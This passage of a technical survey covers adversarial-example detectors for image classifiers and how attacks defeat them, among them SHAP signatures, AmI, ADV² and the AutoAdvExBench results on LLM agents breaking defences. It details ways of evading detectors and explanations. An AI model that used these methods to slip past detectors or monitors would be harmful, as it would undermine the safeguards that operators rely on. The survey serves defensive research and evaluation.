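Developers therefore now tend to write their own attacks. *GraphRectify* uses four that include the detector in their objective. One takes 100 steps, adds momentum, reduces the step size on a schedule and keeps the best result for each image, as one component of AutoAttack does. The four attacks vary the search well, but they all combine a classifier term with a detector term, so they may share a weakness if the two terms conflict.

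A language model that can write and run code might be able to design a new attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 75 implementations of image defences, including detectors. Research code supplied 51 of them, and the other 24 come from a course that presents known defences in simple, readable form. The researchers could reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code.

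The model receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones. Carlini and colleagues guided the models through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with one gradient step, and extend the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences respectively. It broke about 21% of the research defences and 54% of the course defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the course defences (75%) but fewer of the research ones (13%).

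The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course ones, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These results date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do, because coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

Such agents are already cheap enough to be worth trying. In the March 2025 tests, an attack on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A successful attack is easy to verify. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so breaking the benchmark version of a defence doesn't prove that the original is broken. An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence that the defence works. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version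 of the TensorFlow library, mostly because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

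## Can attribution methods reveal an attack?

An attribution method gives each input feature or neuron a number for its contribution to the network's output. Several research groups have tried to detect attacks from these numbers, on the theory that when an attack causes a wrong answer, the network also computes that answer in an unusual way.

### Dividing an output among features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Suppose a network with two input features outputs 0 with neither feature present, 2 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 5 with both.

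How much a feature adds to the output depends on whether the other is already present. If the first feature is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and the second then raises it to 5, so they add 2 and 3. In the opposite order, the second feature adds 1 and the first adds 4. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is $(2+4)/2=3$ for the first feature and $(3+1)/2=2$ for the second. The two values sum to the full output of 5.

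For $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where the sum covers every order $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ contains the features that come before $i$ in that order. A network can't run with part of its input missing, so "absent" means that a reference value, such as an average, takes the feature's place. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ sets of features, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$ sets for 64 neurons. SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, is a family of methods that approximate the values at a manageable cost.

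Leave-one-out attribution is simpler. It removes each feature from the complete input and records how far the output falls. In the example, the output falls by 4 without the first feature and by 3 without the second. These numbers add up to 7, not 5, because the method counts the features' joint effect twice, once for each feature.

### Why an attack might change the pattern

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, start by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. The wheels of a car are a robust feature, because a small change to the image can't remove them. Non-robust features are faint patterns that also predict the class well, but a small change can easily create or destroy them. An attacker limited to small changes can therefore add the faint patterns of a cat to a picture of a car, but the wheels remain. If the classifier then labels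 the picture "cat", non-robust features should account for an unusually large part of that decision.

Fidel and colleagues show an example in which PGD altered an image of an automobile so that the classifier labelled it a cat. The altered image kept some of the contributions typical of automobiles and gained some typical of cats. They describe their interpretation of this mixture as speculation.

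If known attacks always produced such a mixture, attributions would contain evidence of those attacks. But a detector based on the mixture would be hard to evade only if attackers couldn't avoid producing it.

### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues' detector computes a SHAP value for each neuron in the classifier's penultimate layer with respect to each class. Together, these values form an image's "signature". Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 such neurons and ten classes, so each signature contains 640 numbers. The MNIST classifier has 128 neurons, which gives 1,280 numbers. A second network, with three hidden layers, learns to distinguish the signatures of natural images from those of adversarial ones.

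For CIFAR-10, the detector was trained on 19,463 natural and 10,134 adversarial images and tested on another 9,339 natural and 7,995 adversarial images. The adversarial images came from a wide range of attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The detector's AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, and at a false positive rate of 5% it caught a high share of the images from most attacks.

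In a second test, they left each attack out of the training set in turn and tested the detector on it. The AUROC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, so detection didn't depend on having seen the same attack before. But they counted each combination of an algorithm and a norm as a separate attack. When they left out PGD in the L2 norm, for example, the training set could still contain very similar iterative attacks.

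None of these attacks took the detector into account. Fidel and colleagues left testing against attacks that do so to future work, and said it would not be trivial because computing SHAP values is not a differentiable operation.

This is probably a smaller obstacle than it seems. In the last layer, the logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the responses $h_j$ of the penultimate neurons. If SHAP explains that logit, the Shapley value of neuron $j$ is simply

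$$w_{jc}\,(h_j-\bar h_j),$$

where $w_{jc}$ is the neuron's weight for the class and $\bar h_j$ its reference value. A neuron with a weight of 2, a response of 1.5 and a reference value of 0.5 contributes 2. An attacker can differentiate this formula easily.

The formula is more complicated if SHAP explains the softmax probabilities, but all 640 numbers still depend only on the 64 responses. An attacker who gives an altered car the same 64 responses as a natural cat also gives it the cat's signature, without computing a SHAP value. This is the feature matching that defeated the log-odds test, applied one layer earlier. It might not work well enough to fool this detector, but it doesn't need a gradient through SHAP.

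### Leave-one-out scores

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measures how widely the contributions of an image's pixels to the classifier's prediction vary. Each contribution is the fall in the predicted class's probability when one pixel value is set to zero. The score is the interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of these contributions. Contributions varied more for adversarial images than for natural ones, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because attacks push images into unstable regions near a decision boundary.

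The softmax explains much of this, because it is nearly flat where the classifier is confident. With two classes, if masking a pixel reduces the predicted class's logit lead by 0.4, that class's probability falls from 0.52 to 0.43 when the lead was 0.1, but by less than 0.0005 when the lead was 7. The score partly measures the classifier's confidence, so an attack that continues well past the decision boundary should go undetected.

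Yang and colleagues found this weakness, so they computed the same statistic for neurons in the hidden layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain, and trained a logistic regression on the results. With a false positive rate of 10%, the new detector caught over 95% of the images from most of the attacks they tried on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

They also tested it on CIFAR-10 images with varied confidence. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate.

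| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, mixed confidence | PGD, mixed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 0.620 / 17% | 0.753 / 37% |
| LID | 0.649 / 6% | 0.812 / 36% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.640 / 14% | 0.813 / 45% |
| Leave-one-out, several layers | 0.840 / 42% | 0.953 / 77% |

The leave-one-out detector was clearly the best of the four, but it missed more than half of the Carlini–Wagner images. The same trained detector caught 94% of high-confidence Carlini–Wagner images but only 21% of low-confidence ones, so images close to the boundary had become harder to detect.

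These attacks varied in strength but targeted only the classifier. Each leave-one-out contribution is the difference between two outputs of a differentiable network, so an informed attacker could include the score in the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to mask, so each step would take a lot of computation, but the attacker could estimate the score from a random sample of those values.

### Comparing a face recogniser with an altered copy

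*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face recognition networks. It is based on the hypothesis that a correct answer rests on features people recognise, such as the eyes and nose, while an adversarial one does not. The paper calls these features "attributes", which are not the same as attributions. For each attribute, AmI looks for the neurons that respond to it, called witnesses.

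1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. Keep the neurons in each layer whose responses change by more than the median.
2. Copy the original nose into photographs of other people. Keep the neurons whose responses change by no more than the median.
3. Take the neurons that pass both tests as the witnesses.
4. Run a copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons with large responses.
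5. Reject the input if the copy and the original network name different people.

Tao and colleagues needed only ten photographs to find the witnesses, of which there were fewer than 20 per attribute in any layer. To strengthen a witness with response $v$, the copy replaces it with

$$v'=\epsilon v+\Big(1-e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v,$$

where $\min$ and $\sigma$ are the smallest value and the standard deviation of the witnesses' responses in that layer. The published settings are $\epsilon=1.15$ and $\beta=60$. With these, a response three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20%.

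On VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, AmI caught 94% of adversarial images on average across seven kinds of attack, with 100 images for each attack setting. Detection ranged from 85% for an attack that adds printed glasses to 100% for one version of Carlini–Wagner. The false positive rate was 9.91%. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, caught 55% at a false positive rate of 23.3%.

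Tao and colleagues also removed the witnesses for one attribute at a time. Detection hardly changed in most cases, and they concluded that AmI was robust to the choice of witnesses. But the false positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%, so the detector rejected about two or three times as many natural images as it did with all the witnesses.

### An attack that tries again

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that it is not. His attack picks a random wrong identity and makes a high-confidence adversarial image for the original network alone. If the altered copy of the network doesn't give the same wrong answer, the attack tries another identity.

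The attack eventually succeeded on every photograph, taking a median of 25 attempts. It used an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, the limit Tao and colleagues had told Carlini they intended. Carlini did not need to optimise against both networks, though he expected that doing so would be far more efficient.

The 100% success rate is consistent with the published detection rate because the attack can make many attempts per image, while the detection rate counts each attempt separately. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI stops about 97% of them and misses about 2.7%. An attacker needs only one success, and anyone with a copy of the system can make the failed attempts in private. Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. It does make each image without using the defence, but it then uses the defence to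 choose which image to send. An attacker who had to try each image on a live system would typically cause about two dozen rejections before succeeding, which the operator might notice.

### Does a different setting save AmI?

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, objected that Carlini counted only images that fooled both networks, but those are the images an attacker would use. They also argued that AmI could stop his attack with a different value of $\beta$. Ma and Ye developed this work in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025).

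They first reran AmI's published code with the published $\beta$ of 60 and got much lower detection rates. They could match the original figures only by choosing a separate $\beta$ for each attack. "First" and "next" in the table refer to the identity the attacker wanted the network to predict.

| Attack | Published rate | Rerun with $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
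| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't tune $\beta$ in this way without knowing which attack will be used. Lowering $\beta$ also strengthens the witnesses more, which makes the copy's predictions differ from the original network's on more inputs of every kind.

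Ma and Ye then generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code. With $\beta=60$, AmI missed three images that fooled both networks. With $\beta=5$, it caught those three, which Ma and Ye describe as a detection rate of 100%.

| Network's answer and AmI's decision | $\beta=60$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right person, accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right person, rejected | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong person, accepted | 3 | 0 |
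| Wrong person, rejected | 10 | 1,320 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At the lower setting, AmI rejected 92% of the images that the network had recognised correctly. These images came from failed attack attempts, so the figure isn't an ordinary false positive rate, which is measured on untouched photographs. But AmI rejected 6,268 of 6,705 images, and a detector that rejected every image would also catch every attack, so the attacks it caught are weak evidence that it can distinguish them from other images.

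The comparison has other problems. The first column leaves out 2,441 images and contains only 13 that fooled the recogniser, so it is weak evidence of the default detection rate. Even in the second column, about 80% of the attacks failed against the undefended network, which suggests that something was wrong with them. Ma and Ye also reused images made for the old setting, whereas Carlini's method would keep making new ones to beat the new setting.

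They also wrongly criticise the original evaluation for testing only adversarial images. Tao and colleagues reported false positive rates on two sets of natural photographs. Their finding that the results depend on the operating system and software framework is based on four to six images per configuration. The strongest result in their study is the sensitivity to $\beta$, which counts against AmI because no single value reproduced the published rates.

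### Putting the attribution map in the loss

An attacker can also choose the explanation directly. An attribution map shows the contributions as an image, with bright areas where the classifier's answer depends most on the pixels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, presented an attack called ADV² that minimises

$$L(x',t)+\lambda\,\|m(x')-m_t\|_2^2$$

within the budget, where $m(x')$ is the altered image's map and $m_t$ the map that the attacker wants. If $m_t$ is the original image's map, the result is a wrong label with an explanation that looks normal. This is joint optimisation with the map in the detector's place.

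They attacked four attribution methods. Gradient saliency uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. Class activation mapping (CAM) combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. RTS trains a separate network to predict the important region. MASK searches for the parts of an image that most reduce the class's probability when replaced with noise.

The basic attack worked well only against CAM, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it to the other three methods. A gradient map is hard to optimise because in many networks the gradient stays constant over small regions and then jumps. They smoothed these jumps during backpropagation. RTS relies heavily on an encoder that extracts image features, so they added a loss term that draws the encoder's output towards its output for the target class. MASK runs its own optimisation for every image, so they alternated between updating the mask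 and updating the image. They also began with several hundred steps of an ordinary attack, because it was faster to fool the classifier first and correct the map afterwards.

The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50 classifier, with random target classes and a budget of 0.031. Distances are the average difference per pixel between the maps of the original and altered images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

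| Attribution method | Map distance, ordinary PGD | Map distance, ADV² | ADV² success in fooling the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.10 | 0.04 | 100% |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 100% |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 98% |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 100% |

The ordinary attack disturbed the attribution maps, which supports the claim that attributions contain information about known attacks. But the attacker could remove most of that disturbance and still succeed almost as often. The results were similar on a second classifier and on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses.

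Zhang and colleagues then targeted maps unrelated to the image, such as a rectangle or circle in a random place. The classifier still gave the wrong label at least 99% of the time. For CAM, the attack produced a map at a distance of 0.04 from the target shape and 0.50 from the original map. The label and the explanation can therefore vary almost independently, at least for these methods.

An attacker can also optimise images to evade a detector. Local smoothing, a form of feature squeezing, detected about 99% of the ADV² images made to deceive MASK or RTS. After Zhang and colleagues added a term for the detector to the loss, local smoothing detected only 16.5% of the images for MASK and 3.4% of those for RTS, and the attribution maps stayed almost as close to the originals as before.

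These distances don't show whether an attribution-based detector would accept the images. A network trained on SHAP signatures or leave-one-out scores might find traces that an average distance between maps doesn't capture, and neither method was among the four. The experiment does show that a map close to the original is no evidence that an image is unaltered.

### Must the contributions change when the label does?

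Some attribution methods may limit this attack. With Shapley values, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the reference, as 3 and 2 did above. The same is true of integrated gradients, another attribution method. If an attack raises the probability of "truck" from 0 to 0.95, the contributions to "truck" must rise by 0.95 in total, so the map for that class can't stay the same. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for integrated gradients, but add that it may be too loose to prevent an attack.

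The argument also depends on comparing the map for "truck" before and after the attack, but a defender normally has neither the original image nor its map. The defender sees an explanation of the label the system has just given. An unaltered image of a truck that also gets a probability of 0.95 has contributions with the same total, so the total can't be used to identify the altered image. The defender would need to recognise that the contributions come from the wrong places.

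### Several methods at once

An image that ADV² gives a normal-looking map under one attribution method often has an abnormal map under another. Images made to deceive MASK had RTS maps at a distance of 0.74 from those of the original images, compared with 0.22 for ordinary PGD. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using several methods together. An attacker who knows this can add a loss term for each method, an attack that Zhang and colleagues left to later work. Methods also often disagree about natural images, so the defender would have to decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

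They also retrained RTS so that its maps would change as much as possible under their attack. Afterwards, ADV² could no longer produce maps that resembled the originals, and the maps of clean images hardly changed. The result is promising, but it covers only one attribution method and the kind of attack they had used in training.

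## How can a rejection be explained to a person?

Attribution maps describe the classifier's output, but someone reviewing a rejected input also needs to know why the detector rejected it. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a frog "truck", and a detector rejects the photograph because its reconstruction error of 3.4 exceeds the threshold of 3.0. The explanation should tell the reviewer which measurement raised the score, how often natural images score that high, and what label the system would otherwise have given. It also helps to suggest a next check, such as examining the original file or a second photograph of the same object.

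If 2% of natural images have an error of at least 3.4, the reviewer learns more from that percentage than from the error itself. But the 2% figure doesn't mean that the image has a 98% chance of being an attack, because most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

The reviewer may have to decide whether the label is right, whether somebody altered the image, or both. Most people can see that the label "truck" is wrong for a picture of a frog, but they can't see a change of 8 brightness levels, so they need the detector's evidence to tell whether somebody altered the image. Generated images are even harder to judge because they have no wrong label. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort a difficult set of photographs and generated images by eye, and they were right only 54% of the time.

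### Five explanations of one rejection

The table applies five forms of explanation to the frog photograph. Whether each one reports the detector's actual computation depends on the detector.

| Explanation | What the reviewer sees | Does it report the detector's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Map of reconstruction error | Bright areas where the photograph and its copy differ | Yes, if the score is the total pixel error |
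| Class-conditional reconstruction | The frog beside the network's attempt to redraw it as a truck | Yes, if the score is the distance between the two |
| Nearest training images | The training images of trucks closest to the frog in a hidden layer | Partly, if the score depends on distances to neighbours |
| Layer or statistic | The quantity that crossed its threshold, with its usual range | Yes, if the values come straight from the detector |
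| Written account | A few sentences about what looks wrong | No, unless the text is built from the detector's own numbers |

With the L2 norm, the map divides the squared reconstruction error exactly among the pixels. If four pixels have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.52, and the third pixel accounts for 94% of the total. But the map shows where the copy is poor, which isn't necessarily where the attacker changed the image. Fine detail also raises the error in natural images, so the reviewer needs maps of natural images for comparison.

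A class-conditional reconstruction is easier to read. In the capsule network of Qin and colleagues, natural MNIST digits were much closer to the reconstruction for the correct class than to those for other classes. A reviewer who sees a 6 beside a reconstruction that looks like a 1 can spot the problem without any statistics. But the mismatch may not come from an attack. When Qin and colleagues covered the digits with artificial fog, the network mislabelled 83.7% of them, and its detector caught practically all of these errors. The two images show that the label doesn't fit, but not whether fog or an attacker is responsible.

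Showing the nearest training images is the explanation closest to what a density detector computes, but the reviewer would need to see the distances too, since even the nearest image may be far away. For other detectors, the neighbours don't explain the score, although a reviewer who sees a frog beside a row of trucks can still tell that the label is wrong.

The most direct explanation is the statistic itself. The log-odds test, for instance, could report how much the log-odds of "truck" over "frog" fell when noise was added, alongside the usual range for natural images. The Mahalanobis detector could report exactly how much each layer contributed to its score. But a reviewer who learns that layer 12 contributed most still doesn't know what to look for in the picture.

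A vision-language model can explain a rejection in words anyone can read, but the rejected image may have no visible flaw to describe. The human annotators for *XPlainVerse* (2026), a benchmark for explaining deepfakes, saw the original and edited images side by side and had to explain why the edited one looks manipulated, using only visible evidence. This suits a badly edited face, but a model that imitates such explanations could invent a flaw in an image whose pixels changed by only a few levels. The model's expressed confidence is also unreliable. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), these models detect generated portraits better than young adults do, but their confidence reflects their accuracy less well.

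There is also some evidence that detectors don't use the kinds of reasons people give. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark one or two suspicious points in generated images and explain their choices in writing. They compared the marks with heatmaps that 16 explanation methods produced for four detectors. When they grouped the marks by the reason given, such as impossible lighting or a wrong shape, the best average cosine similarity with any method's heatmaps was between 0.18 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. With all the reasons about visual quality combined, it was 0.47. Poletti and colleagues concluded that the detectors rely on combinations of low-level features rather than single concepts. The scores for individual reasons may be lower partly because each group had fewer marks.

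### Checking facts outside the input

A reviewer can't always judge the label by eye, for example when the label is whether a loan applicant will default. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018) considers an applicant for credit insurance who lies about age or income to get a better decision. The method identifies which of the applicant's statements an expert should verify. It needs only the classifier's decisions, not its internals.

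1. Draw 1,000 artificial applications on which the classifier reaches the opposite decision.
2. Draw 100 points on the straight line between the real application and each artificial one, and have the classifier label them.
3. On each line, find the point that best separates acceptances from rejections.
4. Draw more applications around these points, label them with the classifier, and train a small decision tree on them.
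5. List the features that matter most to the tree.

The tree is a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. To test the imitation, Renard and colleagues compared the two models' decisions on 1,000 points around each application. Local fidelity is the share of those points on which the models agree, so agreement on 940 would give 94%. Very close to the application, the tree imitated the classifier better than a global substitute did, but the difference vanished further away.

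Renard and colleagues illustrated the method with the German Credit dataset and a classifier made of 200 decision trees. Changing one applicant's age from 47 to 46 turned a rejection into an acceptance. The method gave credit amount an importance of 0.43, credit history 0.28, age 0.10, housing 0.09 and foreign-worker status 0.07. They conclude that an expert would check age first, because an applicant can easily misstate it. But the method doesn't measure how easy a feature is to falsify, and an expert who followed its ranking would check credit amount and credit history before age.

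The proposal is closer to an audit than to a detector. It treats every application as suspicious and has no score or threshold, so an honest applicant of 46 with the same details would get much the same list. Its advantage is that an attacker can't change the evidence in a birth certificate by adjusting the application. Renard and colleagues called it work in progress and had not yet tested it on adversarial examples made by real evasion attacks, which they planned to do next.

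### What an attacker can do while a person watches

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) presents a framework for attacks on systems that a person supervises, starting with what that person sees.

If the person sees only the input, an ordinary attack works because the image looks unchanged. If the person also sees the model's label, they can tell that "truck" is wrong for a picture of a frog, so the attack succeeds only if they can't judge the label or can't act in time. But showing the label also makes another kind of attack possible. When a doctor misreads a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model outputs the doctor's wrong diagnosis. Vadillo and colleagues call this a *human error confirmation* attack.

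If a person sees an explanation along with the label, an attacker can change either or both. A system might correctly refuse a loan but give the wrong reason, so the applicant fixes the wrong thing. Or it might give a wrong label with an explanation that supports it, which can make the error more convincing than the label alone. A wrong label can also come with an explanation that fits the true class, and if that explanation is vague enough to fit both classes, nobody will notice a contradiction. The hardest attack to hide is a wrong label with an explanation that fits neither that label nor the true class.

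Which of these attacks remains realistic depends on what the person knows and can do.

| Person or situation | Example | Attacks that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| No time to intervene | Self-driving cars, mass content filtering | Any attack that changes the label |
| No expertise | Malware classification | Any attack on the label or the explanation |
| Medium expertise | Difficult medical diagnosis | Those whose explanation fits the visible features or the predicted class |
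| Expertise in some factors only | Classification into broad and narrow categories | Those that agree with the factors the person knows |
| High expertise | Ambiguous text, photographs of several objects | Those that rely on ambiguity |
| The reason matters more than the label | Predicting why a machine will fail | Those that change only the explanation, and those that justify a wrong label |

A heatmap explanation shows which parts of the input the classifier used as evidence but not how it used them, so the same bright region can support several labels. Explanations can also use prototypes, which are typical examples of a class. Prototypes are easier to exploit if they represent general parts or concepts instead of complete objects.

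The framework is an argument about what should be possible, presented without experiments, and it concerns explanations of a classifier's label. Applying it to a detector changes the attacker's goal. An attack that evades the detector raises no alarm, so the explanation matters only when the detector has caught the image and the reviewer can overrule it. In that case, the attacker wants the rejection to look like a false alarm, for instance with an error map that highlights only a busy background.

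### Do explanations improve decisions?

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 320 lay people judged whether a classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the image, the label, the classifier's confidence, a short definition of the class and three typical images of it. Some groups also saw a heatmap, and one group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest to the input. A third of the test images were adversarial, made by PGD with a budget of 16/255, and participants didn't know which. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet and on a harder set of photographs of 120 dog breeds.

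| Additional explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal-perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM is a form of class activation mapping, and extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. Participants did about as well with a map of the most noticeable object, made without using the classifier, as they did with Grad-CAM.

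On adversarial ImageNet images, people shown the nearest training images judged the classifier's label correctly 75.1% of the time, about four percentage points more than those given no additional explanation. On adversarial images of dogs, every explanation made people more likely to accept the wrong label. The nearest training images often showed a breed that few lay people could tell from the true one. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images overall, so somebody who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on dogs.

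Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. Those given nearest images again did better than those given Grad-CAM, scoring 76.7% against 68.0%. On adversarial images alone the scores were 73% and 70%, but these come from only 110 answers, too few to tell whether one method is better.

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a classifier would give each image. Some were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but the classifier confidently mislabels. Participants saw saliency maps, chosen training examples, both or neither. The published regression coefficients imply the following shares of correct predictions for an average participant.

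| Explanation | Natural adversarial images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 95% |
| Training examples | 35% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

Without help, people mostly assumed the classifier recognised the same things they did. Saliency maps corrected much of this, but people still did no better than guessing. The paper's text reports that saliency maps helped about four times as much as examples, but its coefficients support only about twice as much.

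Every explanation also made people worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers. With saliency maps the loss was only 2.6 percentage points, but correct answers are usually far more common than errors. If all errors were of this kind, the maps would improve people's predictions overall only if the classifier was wrong on more than about one image in ten. Similarly, for someone reviewing rejections, a small loss in accuracy on false alarms could outweigh a larger gain on real attacks.

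Recent studies of synthetic images also report mixed results. In *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), 381 UK residents judged deepfake images with an AI system's help. Visual explanations significantly raised their accuracy and trust, but participants often followed the system when it was wrong and ignored it when it was right.

Much of the other work measures whether people like the explanations. In the study for *LayLens* (2025), 15 people each examined ten manipulated images. They preferred simplified explanations to complex ones 65.3% of the time, and 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future, but the study didn't test whether they could detect them. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three experts rated written explanations, but only for images that the detector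 had classified correctly, so the test couldn't show whether the explanations make wrong decisions sound right.

That danger is real for language models' answers in general. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people were at noticing wrong answers. People also rated explanations generated separately from the answer as more helpful than the model's own reasoning traces for understanding how the model had reached it.

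### Testing an explanation

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what produced the score. To test a heatmap, an evaluator can replace the highlighted pixels, compute the score again, and compare the drop with the effect of replacing the same number of random pixels. If the frog's score falls from 3.4 to 2.1 when the highlighted pixels are replaced, but only to 3.2 when random ones are, the highlighted pixels affect the score more than random ones do. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) used a related test, altering the highlighted regions to try to flip a deepfake detector's decision. LIME, which fits a local surrogate to each image, did best of the five methods. The study covered only one detector, so the ranking may differ for others.

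An explanation that matches human expectations may still be unfaithful to the model. Poletti and colleagues measured this match for 16 methods but relied on earlier publications for evidence of the methods' faithfulness. Such an explanation may also fail to help people. Nguyen and colleagues found that the overlap between a heatmap and the labelled object was a poor predictor of whether people would decide correctly, with correlations of at most 0.22.

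*Stability under attack* means that an attacker can't greatly change the explanation within the budget while the decision stays the same. If $E(x)$ is the explanation, the evaluator looks for the largest value of

$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

among changes that leave the decision unchanged. The attack has to include the explanation in its loss, as ADV² did with attribution maps. Written accounts need the same test, because the explanations of vision-language models can mislead even when their predictions are right, as *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) points out.

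A faithful explanation can't be more trustworthy than the score it explains. Demchenko and colleagues note that reconstruction-based detectors of generated images are easier to interpret because they don't rely on a black-box classifier. But their attack raises the reconstruction error. An error map of the attacked image would accurately show a large error, and a reviewer who read the map correctly would conclude that the generated image was a photograph.

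An explanation is *useful* if people make more correct decisions with it than without it. The comparison group should see the same input and alarm without the explanation, and the evaluator should report results for real attacks and false alarms separately. A third group should get an uninformative explanation, because any extra picture might make people pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,150 participants that included such a group, and the uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

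Nobody appears to have run this comparison for a detector of adversarial inputs, let alone with an attacker who targets the classifier, the detector and the explanation together. The existing experiments with adversarial images concern a classifier's label, and those with synthetic images involve a different kind of detector. We therefore don't know whether any of the five explanations of the frog would help a reviewer tell a real attack from a false alarm.

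An experiment could also vary when the reviewer sees the rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements from a person and an AI system gives better accuracy than showing the person the AI's advice. For a detector, this would mean that the reviewer records a label for the image before seeing the rejection and its explanation.
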